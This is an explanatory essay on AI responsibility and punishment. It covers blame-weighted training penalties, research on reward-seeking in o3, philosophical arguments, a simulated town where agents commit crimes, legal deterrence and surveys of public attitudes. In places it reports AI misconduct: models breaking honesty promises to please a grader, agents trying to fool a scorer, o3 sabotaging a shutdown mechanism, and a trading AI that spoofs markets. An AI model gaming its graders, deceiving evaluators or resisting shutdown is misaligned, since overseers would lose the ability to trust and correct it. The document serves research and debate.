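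blame = 1 − (expected time until the event after this action ÷ longest expected time the agent could have secured)

If an event would have happened after 20 steps at the latest, and the agent's action brings it forward to 5, the blame is 1 − 5/20, or 0.75. The calculation includes earlier chances to delay the event, so one disastrous act still counts even if the agent always acts sensibly afterwards. But a usually reckless driver gets no blame for an accident on a day when he drove safely.

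In the experiment, the agent's estimated blame was 0.989 for its own unsafe campfire and 0.002 for the pyromaniac's fire. This changes which choice scores best:

| Albert's choice | Total with the ordinary penalty | Total with the penalty multiplied by blame |
|---|---|---|
| Not camping | −100 | about 0 |
| Camping safely | −90 | about 10 |
| Camping unsafely | −80 | about −79 |

Herlau trained 50 agents with each method. Those using the ordinary penalty learned to burn down the forest, and those using the new one learned to camp safely. When the agents' actions did not always take effect, the estimated blame for the unsafe campfire fell to 0.741, but the agents still made the safe choice.

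The new score is fairer than the old one because it ignores damage that the agent could not influence. The formula would also assign some blame to an agent that could have delayed the pyromaniac and didn't, which seems right if the delay was easy. But a designer has to supply the causal model, and Herlau acknowledges that the method leaves out intention and much else in morality. The agent need not know that burning a forest is wrong. The blame exists only in the designer's calculation, and training still adjusts the agent according to a number.

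### Selected by reward, or seeking it

Some AI researchers argue that reward is a means of selecting models and that models never receive it. A breeder who mates only the calmest dogs gets calmer puppies without rewarding any dog for being calm. In the same way, reinforcement learning keeps whatever habits led to high scores, whether or not those habits are aimed at scoring. In one case, designers scored an agent for reaching a coin that was always at the right end of a game level. When they moved the coin, the agent kept running to the right.

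Training a model resembles rewarding an animal in some ways. A biscuit reaches a dog's brain only as signals that change it, much as an update changes a model. Some training methods also teach part of the system to predict its scores, and a few include a target score in the model's input. But the dog tastes the biscuit and may sit next time because it hopes for another, while the running agent had no such hope.

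However, selection can favour a model that works out what its grader rewards. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) investigated whether this had happened to versions of OpenAI's o3 model. This is hard to tell because a model that aims to please its grader and one that aims to do what its developers intended behave identically whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour.

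The researchers, from OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, therefore gave two copies of the same model opposite beliefs by training each on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles, memos and academic papers. One copy's documents described a world in which the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leaders prefer honesty. The other copy's documents described the reverse. The researchers left out any example of an AI model acting on these preferences, because the copies might have imitated it. They also avoided stating the preferences in the instructions, which would have been easier, because a capable model might have disbelieved them or guessed that it was in a test.

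Each copy was then given a coding task that it could finish only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest. The researchers did this with an earlier and a later version of o3 from the same training run, which was meant to improve ability and included no safety training. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise.

| Version of o3 | Believed the grader rewards finishing the task | Believed the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
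|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Later | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The later version was far more sensitive to what it believed the grader wanted. The researchers found a similar trend for choices with no moral importance, such as single or double quotation marks in code. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the versions sided more with the grader as training went on, against both users and OpenAI's leaders. When users and leaders wanted different things in the documents and the grader was not mentioned, the versions' preference between the two changed little.

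These results call for caution because the strength of the trend varied between evaluations. Both sets of documents also made the earlier version break its promise much less often than it had before reading them, perhaps because they drew attention to honesty. But Højmark and colleagues also tested the method on models they had trained to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leaders, and in short coding tasks it correctly identified whom each model was trying to please. They also tested it on a version of another model that other people had trained to cheat on tests. That version shifted towards the grader's preferences by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model.

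The effect may depend on how a model's makers train it. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, the blogger vigji (2026) tried the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. *Physics of RL*, an essay built around a mathematical toy model, suggests that the variety of training tasks matters. A trick that works in one kind of task earns reward only there, whereas working out what the grader rewards can earn reward in every task. In the toy model, reward-seeking can prevail even if it is very rare at first, provided the training tasks are diverse enough.

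Researchers are now trying to measure such pressures directly. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a method for quantifying why some traits become more common during reinforcement learning. The method is meant to help engineers find and remove the training pressures that favour bad traits.

A model that seeks its grader's approval is a better candidate for deterrence than the agent that ran past the coin, because it anticipates how others will judge an act and adjusts. But adjusting to expected judgment is not yet responding to moral reasons. The promise was the same whichever documents the model had read, but the later version mostly kept it only when it thought the grader cared. A clerk who behaved like this would be dishonest even when he told the truth. Penalising such a model can also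 teach it to hide a behaviour instead of giving it up.

### Aims that nobody chose

In *Reinforcement Learning and the Limits of Moral Responsibility*, Chandra Sripada argues that no reinforcement learner can be truly responsible for what it does. He starts from the reward function, the rule that assigns a reward to each outcome. If the function gives an agent more for cheese than for grapes, the agent will always choose cheese as long as it knows what it is doing and makes no mistakes. It might still end up with grapes by accident, or because it doesn't know which path leads to the cheese.

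An agent cannot learn a better reward function, because learning needs a standard of success and the reward function is that standard. Someone (or, in animals, evolution) has to set it beforehand. An agent with a bad reward function therefore cannot knowingly and competently do good, and Sripada thinks it is intuitively not responsible for the bad things it does.

He considers several solutions. Giving the agent a much larger world to act in would not change its reward function. Making some of its choices random would only make it less predictable. A second, higher reward function could select the first, but somebody would have to set the second.

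A more promising idea is to give the agent the abstract aim of doing whatever morality requires, and let it work out what that is. It might begin by deceiving people for its own benefit, notice that it could not will everyone to do the same, and stop. Sripada replies that another agent, which started with the aim of serving its own interests, could follow the same moral reasoning to the same conclusion and still have no motive to stop.

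The most technical reply compares aims with beliefs. Two people who start with different opinions about a coin will come to agree if they watch enough tosses, so long as neither began by ruling anything out. Perhaps agents with different reward functions would likewise converge on the right aims. Sripada answers that the comparison fails because the reward function corresponds to the standard of accuracy, which stays fixed while opinions about the coin change.

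The argument doesn't rely on determinism, which Sripada counts as a strength. It would also apply to people if human brains are reinforcement learners, which he finds plausible but leaves as an open question for science. His reward functions need not list every goal in advance. For example, a boy born with a liking for his father's company and for displays of athletic skill may come to care about the Detroit Lions, an American football team. If people work like this, Sripada's argument implies that they are not truly responsible for anything either, and many readers will take that as a reason to doubt it.

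It also fits language models less well than it seems to. The agent that ran to the right was a product of its reward function, but maximizing that function was not its aim, and it competently did something that earned no reward. A language model may similarly have aims that differ from what its grader scored, and it keeps them after training, when nobody is scoring it. Sripada could correctly reply that the model didn't choose those aims either, but he would then be relying on the old argument he had hoped to avoid, that people are responsible only if they are responsible for their own desires and values.

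Someone who thinks JoJo's cruelty is his own, although his father instilled it, will not be persuaded by this argument. The same reasoning would deny credit to an agent with a good reward function, because such an agent cannot knowingly do wrong. Yet people do not usually think less of a kind woman for being unable to bring herself to torture anyone.

Hakli and Mäkelä (2019), in *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents*, argue that even a robot with every capacity a moral agent needs would lack the autonomy required for responsibility, because it is a product of engineering. They borrow from the philosopher Alfred Mele the idea that autonomy depends on a person's history. Two women might be equally devoted to their work, one because she became devoted over twenty years and the other, previously idle, because someone altered her brain overnight. They now think and act alike, but the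 second woman's devotion does not seem to be her own. Hakli and Mäkelä argue that a robot is in her position. They add that if a robot cannot be a moral agent, it cannot bear part of the responsibility either.

One reply is that upbringing shapes people too. Children do not choose their parents, their first language or the values they grow up with, and parents use praise and punishment to shape them. Engineers have more control than parents, since they can choose everything a model reads and restart its training if they dislike the result, but their control is far from complete. OpenAI did not set out to produce a model that cheats, so no engineer implanted the cheating as a value, whereas someone did implant the values in the case of the altered brain.

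The more relevant difference between raising a child and training a model is probably in what happens afterwards. A teenager can decide that her parents were wrong about something and gradually change who she is. A language model can write a good criticism of the values it learned in training, but its parameters stay the same unless somebody trains it on that criticism. This is a reason to doubt that present models are responsible for what they do. It would not apply to a machine that could examine its own values and lastingly change them, even if engineers had built it.

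### Whether a penalty can hurt

This leaves open whether training could harm the system being trained. Brian Tomasik thinks even the simple reinforcement learners of 2014 deserved a very small amount of moral concern, because their learning has something in common with how animals learn from pleasure and pain. He guessed that the programs on a graduate student's laptop might matter about as much as one insect, though he admitted making up one of the numbers behind this estimate.

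He suggests that researchers could treat such agents more humanely by using rewards instead of penalties, as some trainers do with dogs and horses. But he also shows that adding a constant can turn every penalty into a reward without changing what the agent does, and he finds it absurd that the difference between happiness and suffering could depend on a minus sign.

Perhaps an experience is bad if the agent would rather have no experience at all. An agent that can end its own run will do so early if it loses points at every step. But people can tell pain from pleasure even if they know exactly when they will die, so Tomasik doubts that this fully explains the difference. He prefers the idea that agents try to escape bad experiences and seek out good ones, but it isn't always clear which they are doing. In one of his examples, a program that balances a pole on a moving cart gets 0 while the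 pole stays up and −1 when it falls. The program would behave the same way whether it was seeking a balanced pole or avoiding a fallen one.

Tomasik also separates liking from learning. In one common method, an agent learns from the difference between the reward it predicted and the reward it got. If it expected a final reward of 5 and gets 3, the difference is −2, so it becomes less inclined to repeat what it did, even though the reward was positive. He suspects that any pleasure would come from the reward, not the difference. Any pleasure would be even harder to locate in a language model trained as described above, because the score arrives only after the model's attempt has ended.

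He concludes that people should be cautious about running vast numbers of reinforcement learners, perhaps even ones that only get positive rewards. If training hurts a model, the first engineer, who gave points for repairs, may have hurt it as much as the second, who took points away for cheating.

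## Penalties tried on AI agents in a simulated society

A penalty in training changes a model's parameters whether or not anyone has told the model about it. Lawmakers instead announce penalties in advance, which can influence only those who consider them when deciding what to do. In November 2026, researchers at CoordX, which develops a system for keeping shared records, published an experiment on whether AI agents consider such penalties. They put ten agents in a simulated town, sanctioned them for crimes and watched what they did next.

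### Ten agents and four crimes

All ten agents in *Guardrails Between Agents* ran on the same version of xAI's language model Grok, and each had a written profile describing its character and aims. The researchers chose Grok as the worst case because a town of ten Grok agents had died out within four days in another company's earlier simulation.

Every game hour, each living agent took a turn and could use any of 39 tools, such as those for moving, talking, working and voting. Four of the tools were crimes: punching another agent, intimidating one, stealing its credits and setting fire to a building. Agents needed credits to recharge their energy, and they died if they spent ten hours without any. They earned credits by working, at a rate that depended on a score called Influence. Punching or intimidating someone added 80 points of Influence, so these crimes could raise an agent's earnings.

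A victim or witness could report a crime. If the report succeeded, the simulation sanctioned the offender at once. The sanction for intimidation, the most common crime, was a loss of 210 points.

The researchers varied how likely a report was to succeed. Under one rule, success was random, with probabilities based on the rates at which police in New South Wales clear up similar crimes, such as 48.6% for intimidation and 6.5% for arson. Under the other, every action left a signed entry in a shared record, so a true report always succeeded. The agents' instructions included which rule applied.

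The first of the four studies had no sanctions. In the second, agents could report crimes only at the police station, and few went there. In the third, they could report from anywhere. The table gives totals over five runs for each rule. Each run lasted three game days in the second study and two in the third. Anchor is the agent that committed most of the crimes.

| Study and rule | All crimes | Crimes by agents other than Anchor | Reports | Successful reports |
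|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second, no sanctions | 191 | 39 | 3 | 0 |
| Second, proof by chance | 267 | 18 | 43 | 17 |
| Second, certain proof | 260 | 9 | 11 | 11 |
| Third, proof by chance | 154 | 28 | 50 | 21 |
| Third, certain proof | 118 | 11 | 39 | 36 |

### What the sanctions changed

In the third study, Anchor committed 233 of the 272 crimes and received 54 of the 57 sanctions. The sanctioned agent committed another crime after 49 of the sanctions, with a median delay of one game hour, which was its next turn. Seven of the other eight sanctions came in the last two hours of a run, when there was hardly any time left to offend.

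In the second study, agents committed more crimes with sanctions than without them, because Anchor's total rose from 152 to about 250. Reporting a crime could also be dangerous. In the third study, offenders committed 32 crimes against agents that had reported them.

The other nine agents look more like people who respond to deterrence. In the third study, they committed 28 crimes when proof depended on chance and 11 when it was certain. They received only three of the 57 sanctions, so they can't have learned much from being sanctioned themselves. If the difference is real, it probably came from the threat of sanctions or from seeing what happened to Anchor.

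The apparent effect may not be real, because the numbers are small and the runs varied a lot. The researchers add that they can't separate the effect of certain proof from the effect of telling agents that proof was certain. That matters more for judging their recording system than for judging deterrence, which always depends on what potential offenders believe will happen to them.

### An agent told to cause conflict

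Anchor's profile told it to "manufacture productive conflict" and mentioned "physical confrontations" as a way to do so. In its written reasoning, Anchor treated being reported as more conflict, not as something to avoid. The researchers conclude that an agent acts from its instructions and profile, so a penalty that doesn't change these may not change its behaviour. They think deterring an agent may depend more on "what the agent is told it wants" than on what happens to it.

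There is a simpler explanation, which is that crime paid. The researchers estimate the expected cost of an act of intimidation in the third study, where agents reported about a third of crimes:

Certain proof: 0.33 × 210 ≈ 69 points

Proof by chance: 0.33 × 0.486 × 210 ≈ 34 points

Both expected losses are smaller than the 80 points gained, so an agent that calculated perfectly and cared only about Influence would also have kept offending. To outweigh the gain, the sanction would have had to exceed about 242 points if proof was certain (80 ÷ 0.33) and about 499 if proof depended on chance.

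A larger sanction might not have stopped Anchor either. In some runs of the second study, the researchers switched off the effects of Influence, which made the points useless. Crime fell in three of the six comparisons and rose in the other three. If Anchor wasn't offending for the points, taking more of them away would probably have made little difference.

With one dominant offender, the experiment is close to a case study. It shows that an agent whose profile calls for conflict can keep offending despite dozens of sanctions, but not how many AI agents would do the same or whether another model with Anchor's profile would. The runs may also have been too short for a bad reputation to matter, or for the other agents to vote an offender out. All three researchers helped design the CoordX system, which can block crimes before they happen, so they have an interest in finding that sanctions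 work badly. However, they registered their hypotheses in advance and published every run.

The fourth study gives some evidence that the more ordinary agents may also have failed to adjust to what happened to them, as Anchor did. In one version, the organisation that ran the town cheated. It hid its own agents' crimes and had innocent agents from two other organisations sanctioned 55 times. None of the 42 genuine complaints succeeded. The researchers expected the agents of the two honest organisations to give up complaining, but they filed 24 complaints on the second day, up from 3 on the first. They also suffered nearly twice as many crimes that day, which may explain part of the increase.

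Penalties worked better in some other simulations that *Guardrails Between Agents* reviews. In one, *Law in Silico*, agents that expected harsher punishment chose crime less often, though each agent made only one decision. In another, a game about giving to others, being able to punish others at a loss to themselves helped agents running on one model keep cooperating.

### Costs that bear on a goal

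*How to Count AIs* bases the case for deterring AI agents on an ability that makes them useful. It points out that an agent pursuing a goal already adjusts to obstacles and drawbacks. If one approach fails, it tries another, and if its computer is slow, it moves the work elsewhere. A legal penalty is another obstacle. Even bacteria swim away from toxins, so an agent need not feel anything to respond to a penalty. It also need not be trained to respect the law. The penalty only has to interfere with the agent's goal, and the agent has to learn this while it is working.

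The article offers skeptical readers an interactive simulation in which real language models face changing legal incentives. According to the article, the models adapt when the expected payoffs shift, even in unfamiliar situations. It gives no figures for how many models adapted or by how much, so the simulation is weaker evidence than an experiment with published results.

Anchor is not a clear counterexample, because its goal was conflict and a sanction for fighting may have helped it towards that goal. But someone could offer the same defence whenever an agent ignores a penalty, by saying that the penalty must not have affected what the agent really wanted. The theory makes a prediction only if people know the agent's goals beforehand, as they did with Anchor, whose profile stated them. In general, though, *How to Count AIs* itself maintains that nobody knows precisely what an AI agent's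 goals are, which makes it hard to choose a penalty that will work.

### From desert to deterrence

In *'Hard AI Crime'*, Nerantzi and Sartor (2024) apply the idea to crimes for which nobody can justly be punished. Their main example is an AI system that trades shares to make as much profit as possible. It discovers "spoofing", which means misleading other traders by placing large orders and cancelling them before they go through. Its makers and users did not intend this and could not reasonably have foreseen it.

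Nerantzi and Sartor contrast the AI trader's case with the "flash crash" of 2010, when a spoofing program contributed to losses of about a trillion dollars in twenty minutes. Investigators traced the program to Navinder Sarao, who could be blamed because the program had followed his strategy. The AI trader chose its own strategy and intended to mislead the market in order to profit. But Nerantzi and Sartor do not think it can be blamed either, because it responds only to reasons that serve its goal and not to moral ones.

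Lawmakers then seem to have to choose between weakening the principle that only the guilty should be punished and relying on civil damages, which may be smaller than the profit from the crime. Nerantzi and Sartor think this dilemma comes from asking who deserves punishment. They would instead ask how to deter the machine, and would do so under separate rules that leave the criminal law for humans unchanged.

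They take their model from the economist Gary Becker, who described criminals as people who compare the gain from a crime with the size of the penalty and the chance of getting caught. Suppose the AI trader expects to make $1 million by spoofing and has a 25% chance of detection. A penalty will deter it only if it is larger than:

$1,000,000 ÷ 0.25 = $4,000,000

Critics have objected to treating people this way. Real offenders often don't know the risks or don't weigh them sensibly. The philosopher Hegel complained that relying on threats alone treats a human being like a dog facing a raised stick. Others say the criminal law should give citizens moral reasons to obey. Nerantzi and Sartor reply that none of these objections applies to the AI trader, because its designers built it to calculate, it has no moral rights, and moral reasons would not influence it. They would still penalise only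 intentional acts, so that penalties don't deter machines from useful work that occasionally causes accidental harm.

The argument is strongest for a program that has an explicit score to maximise. The AI trader has one, and so does Zając's robot, which avoids killing civilians because killing them would probably make its mission count as a failure. An agent built on a language model instead has written instructions and the dispositions it acquired in training. It may pursue a goal persistently without calculating expected gains and losses.

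The penalty would also not have to condemn the machine, so it would be a sanction rather than a punishment in the strict sense. Researchers on a project at the Max Planck Institute for the Study of Crime, Security and Law suggest building a "deterrence formula" into AI agents' decision-making. Only humans could be punished, either for failing to build one in or for delegating carelessly to their agents. If designers subtract the expected penalty from the trader's score, the trader will avoid spoofing even if no court ever collects the penalty. In such cases the penalty is hardly a sanction on the trader, because it works as a safety feature and the threat of punishment is aimed at the designers.

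### Fines for an agent that does not want money

The legal scholar Noam Kolt is more doubtful. In *Governing AI Agents* (2025), he observes that AI agents do not value money or freedom by default, so it is unclear how a fine or confinement would deter them. Designers could try to make agents value these things, but an agent that cared about its own money might put its balance ahead of its client's, which is the kind of disloyalty that the law on human agents tries to prevent. An agent that cared about its freedom might resist being switched off.

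He also thinks many harms come from a lack of ability. A customer service agent that misstates a company's policy in an unfamiliar situation may already be trying to get it right, and it would not learn the correct policy from a penalty.

*Superintelligence and Law* (Kolt, 2026) considers sanctions including banning an agent from certain activities, confiscating its assets, modifying it and destroying it. Kolt expects developers to be reluctant to build in sanctions that could cost them business, and warns that humans may be unable to disable agents more capable than themselves. Even without these problems, the threat of sanctions might not deter agents whose motives are very unlike ours.

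Kolt also worries about agents that respond to penalties too narrowly. The security researcher Bruce Schneier imagines giving an AI all the world's financial data and laws and telling it to maximize profit legally. It would find loopholes that nobody had thought of, and no penalty would apply to them. Kolt would prefer agents with what H. L. A. Hart called an internal point of view, treating the law as a standard for their own conduct and not merely as a list of risks. He admits that nobody yet knows how to build such an agent, or how to tell it from one that only behaves as if it held that view.

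Kolt is right that an agent need not want money for its own sake, but it may need money for other goals. *How to Count AIs* argues that almost any goal requires money, energy and computing power. A fine matters to the AI trader if it comes out of the capital it trades with, but not if its owner pays from another account. This is one reason the article proposes that AIs hold assets through corporations of their own. Similarly, an agent that has to book a hall by Friday has a reason to avoid being cut off from the internet until Saturday, but the same confinement would not matter to it once it had booked the hall.

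### When a threat could work without feeling

A threatened penalty could deter an agent that feels nothing if three conditions hold. The agent must learn of the penalty before it acts, the penalty must set back something it is trying to achieve, and the agent must last long enough to bear it.

People can usually tell an agent about a penalty in its instructions, as the CoordX researchers did. But an agent that knows about a penalty can try to avoid detection. The agents that attacked Hugging Face expected an automatic scorer to check their work and looked for ways to fool it. If the AI trader could reduce its chance of detection from 25% to 5%, the expected cost of a $4 million penalty would fall from $1 million to $200,000, and spoofing would be profitable again.

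Finding a penalty that affects the agent's goals may take some thought. Anchor might have responded more to a threat to cut it off from the other agents, because it could not have caused conflict alone. The researchers did not try this. To test the threat, they would have had to check whether Anchor behaved better before it was isolated, since isolation itself would have prevented its crimes.

Many AI agents exist only briefly. Each agent in the Hugging Face attack was a single run on a single task, so a fine the following month would have come too late to affect it. A later penalty could matter only to an agent whose goal outlasted its run, and it would have to fall on whoever was still pursuing that goal.

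*How to Count AIs* uses identical twins, Anna and Betty, to illustrate the difficulty. Anna gets the blame whichever of them does wrong. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna will never deter Betty. If both are satisfied as long as either one gets what she wants, Anna will happily confess to Betty's crimes, and the authorities will have to punish both. Copies of an AI agent could be in either position.

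Some evidence suggests that the existence of copies affects how current models behave. The article describes tests by Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial runs. Models that already resisted shutdown did so more often when their instructions said that this was the only copy and would never run again. Threatening to delete one copy may therefore have less effect on an agent that knows there are others.

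## Surveys of whether people want machines punished

Punishment matters to victims and the wider public, whether or not it deters the offender. Researchers have therefore asked people whether they want machines punished, and how they divide the blame when a machine and a human are both involved.

### A punishment that people expect to fail

For *The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems*, Lima, Cha and colleagues (2021) surveyed 3,315 US residents through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small tasks. Each participant read about an offence in medicine or war. The offender was an AI program, a robot or a human, and either acted alone or had a human supervisor. Participants rated the offender on a four-point scale, reported here as 0 to 3.

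| Average rating | AI programs and robots | Humans |
|---|---|---|
| How responsible the offender was | 1.48 | 2.34 |
| How much punishment it deserved | 1.42 | 2.41 |
| How aware it was of what it did | 0.54 | 1.92 |

Respondents wanted less punishment for machines than for humans, but still a good deal of it, considering that they thought the machines were barely aware of their actions. They also wanted to punish the manufacturers, supervisors and others connected with the machine, so they did not want the machine punished instead of these people.

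The average answer was 1.42, but participants disagreed sharply. The standard deviation was 1.28, compared with about 1.12 if the four answers had been equally common. Many participants must therefore have chosen one of the extremes, and Lima and colleagues confirm that a significant number wanted no punishment for the machine.

Before reading the story, participants who would judge a machine answered general questions about punishing such machines. The table gives their average answers on a scale from −2 to +2. The last column shows how strongly each answer correlated with the wish to punish, where 0 means no correlation and 1 a perfect one.

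| Question | Average answer | Correlation with the wish to punish |
|---|---|---|
| Would punishing the machine achieve retribution? | −0.89 | 0.28 |
| Would it deter the machine from offending again? | −0.75 | 0.34 |
| Could the machine learn from its wrongful actions? | +0.55 | −0.02 |
| Should such machines hold assets? | −0.96 | 0.11 |
| Should they have physical independence? | −0.55 | 0.21 |

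The last two questions are about assets and independence, which legal punishment presupposes. A machine without assets cannot pay damages, and a court cannot take liberty from a machine that has no independence. Participants were unwilling to grant machines either one. They wanted to punish machines, expected the punishment to fail, and rejected the changes that would make it possible. The researchers found much the same in a second sample of 244 people, chosen to match the US population.

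Lima and colleagues suggest that people may want machines reformed, since learning from mistakes was the only thing people thought a machine could do. If so, retraining the machine might satisfy them. But people who thought machines could learn were no more eager to punish them than people who thought they couldn't (the correlation was −0.02), which counts against this suggestion. Some may have seen retraining as a reason not to punish.

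The answers may also be less contradictory than they look, because the survey left out some purposes of punishment. Lima and colleagues asked whether punishing a machine would deter that machine, but a participant might want a surgical robot destroyed to make hospitals take more care, or to declare publicly that what happened was wrong. The researchers accept that such motives could explain their results.

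### What the robot knew

Criminal law usually requires a guilty state of mind, such as intention or recklessness. In *Playing the Blame Game with Robots*, Kneer and Stuart tested whether people blame machines because they think machines have such states. Their 347 American participants read about Jarvis, a robot that manages potato fields for a farming company. Jarvis is aware of a 20% chance that a new fertiliser will pollute the groundwater, and uses it anyway.

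Participants read about one of three versions of Jarvis. The simplest had concepts such as "potato" and "dollar" but not "pollution" or "human health". The second had all of these concepts, could converse, and could form and test hypotheses about what people were thinking, which psychologists call theory of mind. The third also had something like emotions. For example, it had learned to associate distress with a low battery.

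Participants considered the simplest robot much less reckless than the other two and blamed it less. The second and third got similar ratings, so adding something like emotions made no detectable difference. Himma thinks censure makes sense only for beings that can feel things like shame, but these participants did not seem to require a robot to feel much before they blamed it. Kneer and Stuart conclude that theory of mind is the threshold for blame. This may be right, but the second robot also had more concepts and better language than the first, and the experiment cannot separate the effects of the three.

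In *Guilty Artificial Minds* (2021), Stuart and Kneer compared a robot with a human employee and a company in a similar story about pollution. Their 513 participants thought the act was about equally wrong whoever did it, but blamed the robot somewhat less than the others. Blame depended far more on whether the agent knew about the pollution than on which kind of agent it was.

The researchers also tested whether people meant this literally by letting them choose between saying that Jarvis knew and saying that it "knew", in quotation marks. Participants did not choose the weaker version, even for the robot.

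Stuart and Kneer suspect that this comes from a useful habit that the philosopher Daniel Dennett called the intentional stance. It is easier to predict a self-driving car by supposing that it wants to change lanes than by working through its software. People may go from using this shortcut to believing, mistakenly, that the car has a mind, and then blame it because of that belief.

Participants did more than repeat what the story told them about Jarvis's knowledge. In the first experiment, all three robots were aware of the risk, yet participants still doubted that the simplest one knew it was endangering anyone's health. But both experiments specified the robot's abilities, so they show whom people would blame if a robot had those abilities, and give much less evidence of how people would judge a real system whose abilities are in dispute.

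Stuart and Kneer's oddest result is that people blamed the robot less when the pollution made people ill than when rain washed it away harmlessly. They suggest that once someone has been harmed, people sense the danger of letting the humans escape blame. The drop was barely statistically significant when the robot knew about the pollution and not significant when it didn't, so this explanation is best treated as a guess.

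### Dividing blame between machines and people

Meier, Wylie and Laham (2025), in *Who's to Blame?*, ran three studies with 628 participants in all. Each story, set in driving, medicine or the military, involved a human and a machine acting independently. People put more blame on whichever had broken a norm, regardless of whether it was the human or the machine. In the third study, the more people blamed one of the two, the less they blamed the other.

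Other researchers have found that people do blame humans and machines differently. *Semi-Autonomous Cars*, from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, describes a survey of almost 5,000 people about accidents in which a human driver and an intelligent car had both made mistakes. Respondents put more of the blame on the human.

Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, studied a case closer to today's AI agents, in which a user tells an AI system to make money and it does so by hacking into bank accounts. In the first of five experiments, 50 people rated blame from 0 to 100, giving the AI an average of 78 and the user 45. A second experiment, with about 160 people, varied who made which decisions.

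| Who made the decisions | Blame for the AI | Blame for the user |
|---|---|---|
| The user chose the goal and told the AI to hack | 47 | 87 |
| The user chose the goal and the AI chose to hack | 74 | 50 |
| The AI chose both | 73 | 49 |

Blame depended mostly on who decided to hack. Whether the AI had also chosen its own goal made almost no difference, even though in the last version it was seeking money to gain influence over society.

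Carro and Lagnado then reversed the roles, so that an AI told a human to make money and the human decided to hack the accounts. Participants rated the human's blame at 94, compared with 74 for the AI that had made the same decision. Meier and colleagues' participants seem to have judged humans and machines by the same standard, but these participants did not quite do so.

People also blamed the user less when the story involved more parties. This happened when Carro and Lagnado added a developer who had skipped the security tests, though people rated the AI much as before. In the last experiment, they described the AI as two components, a language model that planned the hacking and a tool that carried it out. The user's blame fell from 50 to 28, although the user had done nothing different. Adding a second AI model to the causal model of the Hugging Face attack changed the agents' scores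 in a similar way. A defendant could exploit this effect by describing its system as a long list of parts.

Kneer and Christen (2023), in *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions*, tested Sparrow's case of the aircraft that bombs surrendering soldiers on 307 people in the United States, Japan and Germany. Half read that the pilot was human and half that it was an AI system. On a seven-point scale, the AI's average rating for moral responsibility was above the midpoint in the United States and Germany, and close to it in Japan. This goes against Sparrow's claim that people "typically baulk" at the idea that a robot could be morally responsible.

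People still rated the human pilot as more responsible than the AI, but they held the general who sent the aircraft more responsible when he had sent an AI. When Kneer and Christen averaged the ratings for pilot and general, they found no significant difference between the human crew and the automated one. Sparrow thinks nobody can justly be held responsible in this case, whereas the public assigned as much responsibility as usual but divided it differently.

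Apart from Lima and colleagues, these researchers asked about blame or responsibility. Their results are little direct evidence of whether people want machines punished, because a person can blame a robot for a death and still see no point in punishing it.

### Danaher's retribution gap

In *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* (2016), which predates most of these experiments, the philosopher John Danaher argues that robots will cause more harm as they take over more activities, and that people will look for someone who deserves to suffer for it. Like Matthias and Sparrow, he thinks that often neither the robot nor its makers will be fitting targets. Even when the makers are partly at fault, their fault may be far smaller than the harm. Danaher calls the resulting mismatch a retribution gap. He distinguishes it from a gap in compensation, which no-fault payments or insurance could fill without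 identifying a culprit.

Danaher cites psychology experiments as evidence that people want retribution. In these experiments, people punish those who break a group's norms even when doing so leaves them worse off. Some say they favour deterrence but choose sentences according to how blameworthy the offender was. Kneer and Christen reply that the evidence is mixed, and that psychologists such as Fiery Cushman have found much support for the view that punishment serves social ends. Lima's participants did not expect to achieve retribution by punishing a machine, but if Danaher is right that people misreport their motives, a questionnaire cannot settle whether people want retribution.

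Those who believe in retribution can object that if nobody deserves punishment, then nobody is escaping a punishment they deserve, and there is no gap in justice. Danaher accepts this, but he is concerned about what people will do when they want a culprit and there isn't one.

People who want someone punished for harm done by a robot may find a scapegoat. Danaher discusses a proposal to hold the heads of robotics companies responsible for their robots, as commanders are for their troops. He recalls that the Allies executed the Japanese general Tomoyuki Yamashita for crimes his soldiers committed in the Philippines, although his communications had broken down and he allegedly did not know about the crimes. A similar rule for companies could lead people to punish executives who had done nothing culpable.

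People could also make the robot a scapegoat. In the comedy *Fawlty Towers*, a hotel owner thrashes his broken-down car with a branch, and Danaher considers whether people might get similar satisfaction from punishing robots. He answers that they would be fooling themselves, and that companies could design robots to encourage this. In one experiment he cites, people blamed a delivery robot more when it was more autonomous and less when it explained what it was doing. A company that wanted its robots to take the blame would therefore have a reason to make them less transparent.

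Kneer and Stuart's results give this fear some support. People thought the farming company less reckless when it used either of the more capable robots. They also seemed to blame it less, but that difference narrowly missed statistical significance. But in Kneer and Christen's study, people assigned the general more of the responsibility when he sent a machine in place of a human pilot. These results suggest that delegating to a machine protects people in charge from being held responsible less than delegating to a human does, but that this protection may increase as machines become more sophisticated.

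Danaher also warns that people may lose trust in the law if courts keep finding no one to punish, and that some may turn to vigilantism. None of these experiments tested that prediction, because none measured trust in courts. The Hugging Face attack did not test it either, because the authorities found a company to sue. The gap would arise only after a serious harm for which no human was much at fault. Danaher adds that opponents of retribution might welcome such cases as a chance to persuade the public that punishment should aim to prevent harm.

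### What victims might accept

In *Till I can get my satisfaction*, Ungless, Horne and Ross (2025) looked for research on what the public expects when AI does harm and found very little. They worry about a "satisfaction gap", in which victims and the public are dissatisfied with the law's decision on whether to punish an AI system.

Punishing the developer is the practical solution, but it may not be enough to satisfy victims. Ungless and colleagues cite the legal scholar Christina Mulligan, who argues that victims cannot simply choose to get satisfaction from someone other than the apparent cause of their suffering. Deleting the AI may not be enough either, if people don't think deletion harms it. Nobody has established whether the public would regard deletion as punishment.

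What people say on reflection may also differ from what they do when angry. In a 2004 experiment that the review describes, a computer program cheated participants by splitting a sum of money unfairly. They gave up some of their own money so the computer would get less, though they later recognised that money meant nothing to it. A victim's first reaction might be harsher than the considered opinions that Lima and colleagues measured.

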